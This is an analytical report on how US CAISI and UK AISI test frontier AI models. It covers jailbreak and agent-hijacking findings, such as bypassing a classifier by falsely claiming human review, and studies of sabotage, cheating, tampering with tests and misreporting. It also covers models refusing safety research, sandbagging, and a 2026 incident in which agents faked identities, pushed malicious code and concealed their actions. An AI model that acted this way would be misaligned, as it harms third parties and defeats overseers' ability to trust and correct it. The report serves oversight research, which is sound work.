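OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) covers ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for the user. CAISI had early access to it and later attacked the released version. Its staff found two new security flaws, which they at first thought were useless because of OpenAI's other protections. They then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the full attack worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, an attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. CAISI reported the problem immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day.

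UK AISI worked on a different problem, the safeguards that stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping with biological weapons. From May 2025, OpenAI gave it:

- prototypes of the safeguards
- versions of the models with some guardrails removed
- the company's internal policy on biological misuse
- the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for danger

OpenAI also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. The two teams met about once a week, and UK AISI sent more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In response, OpenAI changed its products, how it enforced its policies and how it trained its filters. By the end, beating the whole system took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, so a real attacker would probably have been banned before succeeding. OpenAI acknowledges that the testers had help no real attacker would get, and that some of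 the failures would have been much harder to find without it.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar access. The company gave testers models with every level of protection from none to full, documents on how its safeguards worked, and live scores from its classifiers, the filters that check for attempts to get round the safeguards. The testers found they could get past an early classifier by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the material. They also hid harmful requests in ciphers or broke them into harmless-looking pieces. One attack worked so generally that Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of fixing the single flaw.

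It is not entirely clear how deep the access went, but it probably didn't include training data, although CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* reported that it did. Neither company lists training data, and The Star's 2026 article says that UK AISI's researchers don't receive information about how the top models are trained.

These accounts are good evidence that the institutes are competent and that deep access makes them more effective. The companies chose what to disclose and had already fixed many of the faults, but they had little reason to invent embarrassing ones. The accounts are much less useful for judging a report of misaligned behaviour. Every flaw they describe involves an outsider attacking the product or getting round its safeguards, not a model deceiving a user who had asked for nothing harmful. OpenAI shared written reasoning, but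 only from the models that monitor ChatGPT, so it wouldn't explain why ChatGPT had told a programmer something false.

The companies also published most of the details. On the same day, the AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* described the work briefly and sent readers to the companies' websites for more. NIST (2025) did much the same about two weeks later. OpenAI dates CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent to July, so its users heard about the flaws roughly two months later.

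Waiting for a fix before publishing is right for a security hole, since publishing first would put users at risk. It suits deception less well, because there may be no quick fix for a model that produces deceptive reports about its work, and programmers who know about the problem can protect themselves at once by checking the code. If an institute waited for the developer to deal with the problem before publishing, users would go on trusting those reports.

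### Testing without legal force

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and society, argued in *Safety first?* (2024) that voluntary testing leaves testers without enforcement powers. It cited reports that three of the four major developers had failed to give UK AISI the early access it had requested to their latest models. When companies did give access, the testers could usually only send prompts to the model and couldn't see the training data. A company could also supply one version for testing and sell another, with changes that made the results irrelevant. The testers couldn't delay a release or set conditions on it, whatever they found. The institute compared this to a system in which drug companies write the standards for their own medicines and the regulator can't refuse approval. It wanted a law that would force companies to hand over models, training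 data and documents, and let UK AISI and other regulators block products that seemed too dangerous.

Members of Parliament have since made similar complaints. In the May 2026 debate, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds said that UK AISI's testing before release had not stopped the chatbot Grok from producing more than 3 million sexualised images, and asked whether it was time to review the voluntary approach. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their limits and hacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face. The chair of the Commons science committee, Chi Onwurah, then wrote to the government to ask whether it still believed voluntary commitments were sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

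The government replies that the law already applies when people use AI, and that cooperation with developers works. On the first point, Narayan told Dodds that a number of the Grok images were illegal and that the government would enforce the law. He also mentioned new powers to bring unregulated chatbots under rules on illegal content. On the second, a minister told Parliament that developers respect UK AISI and "that is why it has early access", according to Westminster Brief. By October 2025 the institute had tested more than 30 models in voluntary collaboration with companies.

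The second point has some merit. OpenAI built special configurations for UK AISI's tests, and its engineers met the testers almost every week. A law can make a company hand over a model, but it would be unlikely to get the company's engineers to explain the weak spots so willingly. But a company that cooperates by choice can stop, and the government's first point is little help before a release, when nobody has broken a law yet, so the Ada Lovelace Institute's objection is strong for unreleased models.

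The objection matters less when a model is already on sale, because an institute can test it without anyone's permission. Getting the result published is harder. Even if Parliament granted UK AISI every power on the Ada Lovelace Institute's list, it could still publish only selected results. A law would also have to cover publication to help the programmers.

### What an institute's silence is worth

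Selective publication can mislead even if every published report is accurate. The following example, including its publication rates, is invented.

Suppose an institute tests 10 models and finds that 4 misbehave. If it publishes 90% of its clean results but only 30% of its bad ones, it will publish, on average, 5.4 of the 6 clean results and 1.2 of the 4 bad ones.

| | All tests | Published | Unpublished |
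|---|---|---|---|
| Models that misbehave | 4 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| Clean models | 6 | 5.4 | 0.6 |
| Total | 10 | 6.6 | 3.4 |
| Share that misbehave | 40% | 18% | 82% |

Someone who reads all the published reports would conclude that about 18% of models misbehave, when the true figure is 40%, even though no report contains an error. This can happen without the institute deliberately hiding anything. A rule against publishing sensitive information will hold back more bad results than good ones, because a successful attack is more sensitive than a failed one.

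The 82% is a reason to treat silence as a warning only if people know that the institute tested the model. Suppose there are 30 models on the market, the institute tests 10 without saying which, and 40% of the other 20 misbehave too. On average, 23.4 models then have no published report, and 10.8 of them (46%) misbehave. A model with no report is therefore only slightly more likely to misbehave than one picked at random.

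In its January 2026 answer, the government declined to say which models UK AISI has tested, so the institute's silence about a model is almost uninformative. The institute may never have looked at the model, or may have tested only whether it helps with weapons. It may have found nothing and not written it up, or found a fault and told only the developer. The silence is therefore very weak evidence, both for a company that says "the government institute has raised no concerns" about its model and for a critic who alleges a cover-up. CAISI's silence is even weaker evidence while the administration's June 2026 halt on its reports applies, because CAISI would publish nothing whatever it found.

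Selective publication can also make models look worse than they are. If the invented institute published 90% of its bad results and 30% of its clean ones, 67% of its published results would show misbehaviour. Sceptics suspect roughly this of nonprofits that want to warn the public, and it is fair to ask those nonprofits about it. It is just as fair to ask how far METR's terms with developers limit what it discloses. Either kind of selection distorts the overall picture more than it weakens a single report. If a nonprofit publishes the prompts and the model's full answers, and others get the same result, the number of unpublished clean results doesn't matter. But if it reports only that a model misbehaved once in many attempts, readers need to know how many attempts there were.

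The government could remove much of this uncertainty without revealing any secrets. Once a model is on sale, UK AISI could state that it has tested the model and list the kinds of risk it tested for, even if it withholds the results. It drafts its reports before it receives a model, so it already has the material for this list. Readers could then tell an untested model from one whose results the institute had withheld.

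## What have the institutes published about misaligned behaviour?

Until November 2025, UK AISI had published very little about misaligned behaviour, too little to settle a dispute over a model that deceives programmers. Since then it has published several studies that name the models and report unflattering results, while CAISI has published one.

### Counting the posts

UK AISI published 74 blog posts between January 2025 and 26 October 2026. The table counts each post once, by its main subject, based on the title and one-sentence summary in the institute's blog list. Most posts on the list have dates, and the table counts the rest under the year of the posts next to them.

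| Main subject | What counts | 2025 | 2026, to 26 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | What models can do, and how to bring it out in tests | 5 | 12 |
| Safeguards | How to stop people from misusing or attacking models | 6 | 2 |
| Misaligned behaviour | How models act against what users or developers intend | 1 | 8 |
| Control and oversight | Ways to detect or contain a misbehaving model | 5 | 2 |
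| Other | Partnerships, plans, grants, statistics, software, effects on society | 16 | 17 |
| Total | | 33 | 41 |

The number of posts on misaligned behaviour rose from one in 2025 to eight in the first ten months of 2026. Excluding posts in the "other" row, those eight made up a third of the 2026 total, and posts on capability made up half.

Of the eight posts, two are about an accident in July 2026, when agents in one of the institute's own cyber tests acted against real people and organisations. One is about whether chatbots admit to being AI, and another is about sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The other four cover planned research into models that sabotage work, cheat or exceed their instructions.

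Control posts are counted separately from those on misaligned behaviour because control research generally tests whether a monitor catches a model that researchers have told or trained to misbehave. It provides little evidence of how often a product misbehaves when nobody asks it to. Combining the two categories would give six posts for 2025 and ten for 2026, close to the capability figures.

The count also gives a short notice the same weight as a long technical report. AISI's broadest publication of 2025, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, draws on two years of tests on more than 30 systems and mostly covers capabilities and safeguards. For example, success rates on the institute's self-replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. But AISI reported no evidence yet that models, unprompted, try to copy themselves or deliberately do badly in tests. It added that the report wasn't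 meant to compare specific models, so a customer couldn't use it to check one. Capability work has continued since the count ended. AISI published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* on 1 December 2026.

CAISI has published too little for a similar table. The research blog on its NIST page has one entry, about models that cheat in evaluations, and the news item beside it is an assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2. A joint assessment with UK AISI of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, also dealt with cyber capabilities.

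### Would a model sabotage safety research?

AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment*, the only 2025 post on misaligned behaviour, concerns a risk that arises as AI companies increasingly use models to help develop other models. A model that had learned to protect its own abilities, or those of its successors, might weaken their guardrails or slip bugs into the software that monitors them. The institute looked for this behaviour in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.5.

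*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) gives the full method and adds OpenAI's GPT-5. The team told each model that it was a research assistant at an AI company. A second model, always Sonnet 4.5, simulated everything else, writing the user's messages and the output of the tested model's commands. The team used Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, and adapted it to resemble Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product.

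The scenarios varied in four ways:

- the purpose of the research, such as making a model less inclined to preserve itself or simply better at mathematics
- the task, such as writing training data or choosing a monitor
- whether the research would change the model under test or a different one
- whether the assistant worked alone or with a user

In each scenario the assistant could sabotage the research by quietly doing the job badly. An automated grader flagged a small share of the runs. Team members read some of the flagged runs and judged them all false alarms, usually because the model had given a reasonable justification for a poor choice. They therefore found no sabotage by any of the four models.

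The institute found that Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 often refused to help with safety research, giving reasons such as that some self-preservation is legitimate or that people should supervise changes to a model's own training. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 refused much less often. Outside the tests, Sonnet 4.5 also refused to help a member of the institute's staff format the text of the test scenarios, on the grounds that the research involved deception. An open refusal is a much smaller problem than a false report of success, because the user knows about it and can get the work done another way.

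In April 2026 AISI published a follow-up, *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*. It used 297 scenarios to test four newer Anthropic models: Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and unreleased versions of Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. Again, no model started any sabotage, and the two newest almost never refused.

A test that finds no sabotage does not rule out rare sabotage. If a model sabotages a fraction p of its jobs, the chance of seeing no sabotage in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Finding none in one run of each of the 297 scenarios would therefore be compatible with a sabotage rate of up to about 1%. Repeated runs would lower this limit, but only for jobs like those in the test.

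The follow-up also included a new test, with less reassuring results. The researchers gave each model a half-finished job in which an earlier agent had planned and begun sabotage. A well-behaved model should notice the sabotage and correct it. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none.

When Mythos Preview continued from a history that included reasoning about sabotage, in 65% of cases its private reasoning did not match what it told the user. The figure for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 was 5–8%. The institute doesn't know what causes the difference. It considers this test less direct evidence than the first, because somebody else's sabotage is an unusual starting point. But companies pass work from one model to another, and the result shows that Mythos Preview will sometimes present bad work as good without being told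 to.

### Cheating in cyber tests

The cheating study is closer to the programmers' complaint, because the models had real tasks to complete and took improper shortcuts. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) defines cheating as reaching the goal in a way the task shouldn't allow, by acting outside the task's scope or against its explicit rules. The definition doesn't require an intention to deceive.

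The institute already ran tests in which a model has to break into a simulated system and find a hidden string of characters, within set limits. For this study, it used a language model to read the records of those tests, including the tested models' reasoning where available, and mark any cheating. Staff had checked this monitor against examples they had found by hand. The monitor can still miss cases, so the institute treats the cheating rates as lower bounds.

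Every model tried to cheat without being prompted to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs (67 of 475), GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and Mythos Preview in 7.8%. With 475 independent runs, chance could move GPT-5.4's figure by about three percentage points either way. The differences between the three OpenAI models could therefore be due to chance, but the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is probably real.

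Common forms of cheating included searching the internet for solutions and attacking systems that were not the target. A configuration error had made one test impossible to solve, and during that test the model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own infrastructure. This attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

These are rates of attempts. The institute reads the records behind its published capability results by hand and believes that successful cheating has not inflated those results.

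When the researchers asked afterwards, the models did not reliably admit what they had done, and they called it wrong less than half the time. This is the most useful result for someone weighing a complaint about deception. The models often described a prohibited action as allowed, perhaps because they had misunderstood the rules. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. So a programmer who asks a model whether it tampered with the tests can't rely on the answer.

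### Two accounts of GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra offers the best chance to compare a developer's account of a government test with the tester's own. OpenAI released the model on 3 September 2026, and the system card it published that day included a section on UK AISI's findings. The institute published its own post and technical report on 28 September, so customers had only OpenAI's account for 25 days.

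AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a test of Astra before its release, in which other language models simulated the computers and the people. AISI ran the test because models taking cyber evaluations had attacked real outside targets, sometimes by tampering with software that other people build into their own (a supply-chain attack). To see what Astra would attempt, AISI turned off the classifiers that normally block such activity.

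OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which Astra received a hard cyber challenge that earlier attempts had failed to solve, in an environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra went outside the scope in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly. Its actions in the simulations included inventing identities to deceive developers and making honest contributions to a project to win trust for malicious code.

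The steep drop suggests that clear instructions prevent most of the behaviour. Astra may sometimes have misunderstood vague instructions, but that probably doesn't explain every case. In a subset of runs that were more likely to provoke the behaviour, Astra always considered the scope in its reasoning but still often went beyond it. It frequently tried to ask the user for permission, and sometimes carried on after receiving only an automated message.

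OpenAI reports all this frankly in the card's section on the institute's work, probably using wording that the institute supplied. The section gives the rate at which Astra made these attacks but omits the institute's main result, that Astra made them more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did. At the top of the card, OpenAI calls Astra "better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol" and better at staying within its authorised scope. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a shorter summary for the launch, repeats these claims and doesn't mention UK AISI's finding.

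OpenAI had evidence for its claim. In one of its own tests, it gave models extremely hard hacking problems and planted an easier target that was off limits. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the forbidden target 55.4% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI also replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with each model, and its monitor raised 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol.

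Astra looked better than Sol in OpenAI's tests and worse in the institute's. Both results can be right, because a model may have learned to leave a planted target alone without learning to stay off the internet. OpenAI acknowledges that a zero in its test doesn't establish good behaviour elsewhere, and on 9 September it expanded the card's discussion of such limits. The institute helped customers by finding a situation in which the newer model did worse, which OpenAI had little reason to look for.

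*GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) reports a figure more than twice the card's 12%. The reason for the difference is unclear. The institute was still running follow-up experiments when the card appeared, so the two figures may cover different runs or count different actions. Either figure should be quoted with its source.

### What CAISI found in its old test records

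CAISI's nearest equivalent is *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, from November 2025. CAISI built a tool that uses a language model to search the records of tests it had run for other purposes, and staff confirmed every case of successful cheating that they reported. The numbers were small:

- On 40 hacking challenges, GPT-5 found a published solution online three times and OpenAI's o3 did so once.
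- On 498 software repair tasks, with one run per model, o3 twice looked up how someone else had already fixed the fault.
- On the same repair tasks, o4-mini passed the tests five times without properly fixing the code.

The five o4-mini cases closely match the programmers' complaint. In one, the model had to fix a bug that made a check in the code fail, but it disabled the check and submitted the result. Five in 498 is about 1%, and unsuccessful attempts were much more common. Every model that CAISI examined for guessing the answer to a hacking challenge did so at least once. Five models edited the test files on repair tasks, which had no effect because the scoring system restores those files first.

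CAISI warned readers not to treat the figures as absolute measures of any model's behaviour, because different models had taken different tests and the tool could miss cases of cheating. It wrote about cheating mainly as a threat to accurate measurement. Although CAISI has a duty to promote American technology, it named OpenAI and Anthropic models and showed what they had done. Its figures did not show the Chinese models in the same records cheating successfully more often. This is some evidence of CAISI's independence, at least in 2025.

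### Can anyone check the results?

| Study | Were the models on sale? | Who published the result | Can outsiders rerun it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, research sabotage, 2025 | Three were, one was not | The institute | Roughly, since Petri is public but the institute adapted it |
| UK, research sabotage, April 2026 | Two were, two were not | The institute | Roughly, for the same reason |
| UK, cheating, July 2026 | Not stated | The institute | Unlikely, as it keeps details of high-risk tasks private |
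| UK, GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | No | OpenAI, then the institute | Roughly, but the public model has its classifiers on |
| US, cheating, November 2025 | Yes | CAISI | Mostly, since two of the three sets of tasks are public |

Astra is the clearest case of a developer publishing first. Anthropic may also have summarised the sabotage results in its system cards before the institute published its posts, because such cards often include outside testers' findings.

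The American study is the easiest to check because anyone can give a current model the public software repair tasks and read what it does. UK AISI has published excerpts, rates and descriptions of its methods, but repeating its work exactly would also require its scenarios, its version of Petri and, in some cases, a model the public never had access to. Government involvement does not make a study easier to check, and a nonprofit that released its full prompts and records would do better than UK AISI on this.

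### What can a staged test prove?

The main technical objection to these studies, which applies to any tester, is that the scenarios are artificial and evaluation awareness can distort the results in either direction. A model might behave well because it responds to signs that it is being tested, or misbehave because it treats the scenario as a game in which nobody can get hurt.

The sabotage studies face the problem that models may recognise a test. In the 2025 scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 26.5% of cases without its reasoning mode and 36.3% with it. The figures for the unreleased Opus 4.5 were 12.7% and 17.1%. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but the institute couldn't read GPT-5's reasoning, so this is weak evidence that GPT-5 didn't recognise the tests.

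The second problem arises with Astra, whose reasoning often considered whether the environment was simulated and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. If Astra attacks outside targets only when it has rightly concluded that they are fake, the 60 runs are much weaker evidence of what it would do on the real internet.

UK AISI's first response is to make the tests more realistic and measure whether that worked. Souly and colleagues took records of real work their coworkers had done with Claude Code, recreated the same tasks in their simulator, and asked models to tell the two apart. The best model was right only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The simulator was therefore convincing for ordinary coding, but models could still distinguish the sabotage scenarios from everyday work when asked, often citing the high stakes.

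Their second answer is that if a model becomes suspicious because a task is sensitive, not because the setting looks fake, the same task would also make it suspicious in real use, so the test would still predict its behaviour. This is persuasive for tasks that real users give the model, but less so for sabotage scenarios that few models have met in practice. By April 2026, the institute had reported that all four of the newer models it tested could reliably recognise the scenarios when asked.

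On Astra, the institute replies that in earlier incidents, models from other developers had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they acted outside their scope. A model's belief that nothing is real is therefore a poor guarantee of safety, because the belief may be false. This is a reason to take the 60 runs seriously as a warning, but the 12% figure is not an estimate of how often Astra would attack someone in ordinary use.

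Apollo Research, a private tester that also examined Astra before its release, reached a similar conclusion. It found that the model's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at one high setting and 50.6% at the highest. According to OpenAI's card, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour under these conditions were not substantial evidence either way.

Later evidence suggests that the caution was justified. UK AISI found no sabotage of safety research by Astra. Two months after the release, Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*, reported that Astra had quietly underperformed on safety research tasks such as red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), and that OpenAI's monitors had mostly missed it. A model strongly trained against hacking might hold back on such tasks for that reason,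 so this doesn't prove deliberate sabotage. But the behaviour is very close to what the institute had looked for, and OpenAI was better placed to notice it because it had access to the model's daily work.

The objection applies less to the cheating studies. Nobody staged a scenario to tempt the models into misbehaving, and the models knew they had a task to pass. It is still uncertain whether a model that cheats in a hacking contest would also cheat a paying customer. But cheating in these studies is good evidence that a model has the tendency, even if the rate differs in real use. When a model doesn't misbehave in a staged test, that is much weaker evidence of how it would behave in real use, whoever ran the test.

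### Mandate, confidentiality or choice?

CAISI's mandate explains most of the gap on the American side, because its duties centre on weapons and hacking. Its one study of cheating drew on records it already had, and was done because cheating distorts capability scores.

The British institute's slow start on misaligned behaviour was probably because the science was difficult. Its mandate can't be the reason, since the topic has been on its research agenda since May 2025. When it published its first results, it described tests for misalignment as "still nascent" and said that whether a model will misbehave is a much harder question than what it can do. It had to build a convincing simulator before it had anything to report.

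Confidentiality is harder to assess, because outsiders can't see what has been withheld. The institute has evidently been free to publish some damaging results and name the models. But the rates in all four British studies are for Anthropic and OpenAI models. None of the studies reports on a Google model, even though the institute had early access to Google DeepMind's Gemini 3. It may have tested Gemini for other things, or found Anthropic and OpenAI easier to work with. It may also have results that it can't release.

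The institute's choice of subjects matters more for the programmers. It mainly studies behaviour that could become catastrophic, such as sabotage inside an AI company or attacks on other people's software. None of its planned studies measures how often a coding product reports unfinished work as finished to an ordinary customer. OpenAI ran a test of that kind itself, on coding tasks chosen to provoke dishonesty, and found that GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work about four times as often as Astra. An outside tester should check a developer's comparison of its own products.

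UK AISI could test released models for misaligned behaviour with an ordinary account and its existing methods. CAISI is even closer to doing this, because it could repeat the 2025 study on current models with little extra work, using its search tool and the public repair tasks. However, the public would probably not see the results while the June 2026 halt on CAISI's assessments lasts.

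## What did the UK institute do when its own test went wrong?

The unflattering results UK AISI had published by mid-2026 embarrassed developers more than the institute. That changed in July, when AI agents in one of its cyber tests attacked real people.

The exercise compared a new cyber range with an older one. A cyber range is a simulated network that an agent must break into and search for a hidden piece of data. The institute ran seven models a total of 122 times. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents left the exercise in 10 of those runs and took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run.

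In the worst incident, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new name. The maintainer rejected the code. Another agent posted public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it left behind. The institute found no resulting harm, but it acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm.

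Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). The other five models did not misbehave in any of their 44 runs. These percentages are poor estimates of how often each model would misbehave again. The runs were not independent, because some agents built on what earlier ones had left online, and most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort.

### A week from the alert to the report

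On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through an anonymity network. The team running the exercise started reading the agent's records within minutes and found the malicious code. Within an hour of the alert, staff had stopped every run and isolated the machines. But the unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July, so nobody had noticed it for up to three days.

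The institute published its report on 4 August, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). It had first told GitHub, the website where the agents had been active, and worked with the company to remove what the agents had left there and notify the users they had contacted. A week is short compared with the roughly two months that users of ChatGPT Agent waited in 2025 to hear about the flaws CAISI had found.

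The institute named both models and their developers and said how many times it had run each model, even though it depends on the developers' goodwill for access. In January, the government had refused even to say which companies' latest models the institute could access. The institute could have issued a short notice without naming the models, though it probably could not have kept the incident completely secret. The malicious code was on a public website, a maintainer had rejected it, and a member of the public had become suspicious of some code and opened it in an isolated environment.

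### What the institute admitted about itself

The report listed the institute's own contributions to the accident, along with plans to fix most of them.

| What the institute admitted | What it promised in August |
|---|---|
| It gave the agents open internet access | Tighter network controls, and staff must justify any internet access |
| It ran the models with the developers' cyber filters off | No change |
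| It misconfigured some prompts, so that the agent wrongly believed it couldn't solve the task within the rules | Checks that each task is correctly specified and has a solution by the intended route |
| It had no monitoring built to watch the exercise as it ran | Live monitoring that can flag or block an action |
| It did not tell the agents to avoid using the internet in this way or deceiving people | Limits, set in advance, on what an agent can do if it exceeds its task |

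The institute allowed internet access because agents needed it to download tools and a human attacker would have it too. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models, and admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced".

The institute also wrote that it had not anticipated agents using the internet against real people, but it already had evidence that combining a badly configured task with internet access was risky. Its study of cheating, which AISI dates to 21 July, four days before the trouble started, described an attempt to reach the institute's own infrastructure under those conditions.

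Two outside experts responded differently. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the private tester Apollo Research, defended both the experiment and the decision to disclose what happened. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, criticised the lack of monitoring. As a tester himself, Hobbhahn understands why such experiments need permissive conditions, but he also has an interest in the public tolerating them.

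Martin's criticism is hard to answer. Open internet access made the test more realistic, and switching off the filters let it measure the models' full abilities, but the lack of live monitoring had no such benefit. Someone watching the agents could have stopped them on the first day without making the result less useful. Hobbhahn may still be right that the institute did well to disclose the accident.

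The institute is less frank in how it presents the accident. It calls the behaviour "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover" and says that it surfaced in a controlled evaluation. But the same report shows that the exercise was measuring hacking skill, and that the institute discovered the deception because a general security alarm went off.

On 1 October the institute published an update on its security changes and the work still to do. Open internet access is no longer standard in its cyber tests, according to Anthropic. In August the institute said it was auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour. The audit matters because the institute missed this activity for three days and may have missed other cases. When Anthropic searched its own old records more widely this summer, it found an incident from January that its first search had missed.

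### How much was the set-up to blame?

Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, summed up the incident as the institute accidentally attacking others while testing models with their safety filters off. The analyst firm Constellation Research similarly argued in *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* that models don't necessarily go rogue on their own, but people can easily set them up to run an attack.

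The set-up mattered. Customers can't buy these models in the configuration the institute tested, and few ask a model to break into a network. The institute warned that it had seen a few events under very specific conditions and couldn't say how likely they were under other conditions.

But the set-up only partly explains the agent's behaviour. Turning off the filters let the agent attempt more, but nobody had trained or told it to invent identities or disguise what it had done. The faulty prompts don't fully explain it either, because in some runs the agent went outside the exercise despite having the instructions it needed to solve the task properly.

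The incident is therefore strong evidence that Mythos 5 can deceive real people without being asked to. It also makes the programmers' complaint about false reports more plausible, since the agent hid what it had done when someone challenged it. But this agent had been asked to attack something, so the incident is weak evidence of how often a coding assistant would deceive customers in ordinary work.

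### Why did Mythos 5 act this way?

During the exercise, Mythos 5 called its targets "personas". One innocent explanation is that it thought they were fictional characters in the test. In August the institute said its evidence on this was mixed and it couldn't yet be certain. This caution was wise. In July Anthropic had said that Claude models in some separate incidents appeared to attack real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It later wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the models said they believed.

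The institute published its investigation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), on 23 October. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so during long tasks it occasionally condenses its work into a summary and continues from there. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, removed misleading words such as "persona", and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise, or that the internet was real.

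They then let the model continue its task from each edited summary, inside a simulator with no internet connection. In separate runs with the same summaries, they asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise. They tested nine levels of added information, from none to all 16 pieces, and let the model continue 25 times at each level.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section that said "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in 3 of 25 runs. These counts include runs in which the model only prepared an attack. In July, the institute had given the agents no such explicit ban.

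Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack in situations where they said, when asked, that it would cause harm. The seventh, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, never attacked, possibly because it suspected a test of its alignment. The result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, three models (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5) showed a clear mismatch between answers and actions. Even so, a programmer can't assume that a coding model will avoid an action just because it correctly calls that action wrong when asked.

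Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 bad arguments that models gave for thinking the maintainer was fake. One was that the maintainer used an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers do. Another was that the maintainer could not be real because a proper exercise would never involve attacking a real person, which is circular. All the bad arguments they found favoured the conclusion that let the attack go ahead. Mythos 5 gave more of them than Anthropic's less capable models did, so a lack of ability is unlikely to explain them.

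The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training had rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish a task. They acknowledge that they have only indirect evidence for this cause, because they lack detailed information about how Anthropic trained the model. They also relied heavily on the models' reasoning and answers, which may not reflect what drives their behaviour.

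The institute put eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges to find out whether the July attack was a one-off. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. The rate was 32% for GPT-6 Astra, 8% for Opus 4.8, 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 1% or less for Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5. The simulator has weaknesses, and Astra stated in 89% of runs that its results were fabricated. But Mythos 5's high rate makes it very unlikely that the July attack was a fluke.

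### What the developers said

Anthropic published its own analysis on the same day as the institute. Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, reported that the company called its model's behaviour severe. Anthropic also pointed out that the institute had deliberately enabled internet access and had run the model without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general release models.

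The institute and Anthropic had worked closely together, sharing their findings and agreeing who could read the full records. They still disagreed on a commercially important point, though such close cooperation could have led to a soft verdict. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that they disagreed about why newer models behaved better, with improved training and awareness of being tested as the rival explanations. In its analysis of its own incidents, Anthropic had suggested that updated training had reduced biased reasoning.

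Järviniemi and colleagues could not confidently attribute the lower attack rates of Anthropic's newer models to better alignment. Mythos 5's reasoning raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the newer models showed much more awareness of one. The newer models may simply be better at spotting the test.

Another result supports their caution. When Anthropic simulated one of its own incidents, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still misbehaved about 30% of the time, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. In the institute's challenges, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 misbehaved 1% of the time or less. A customer should not assume that either rate will hold in practice.

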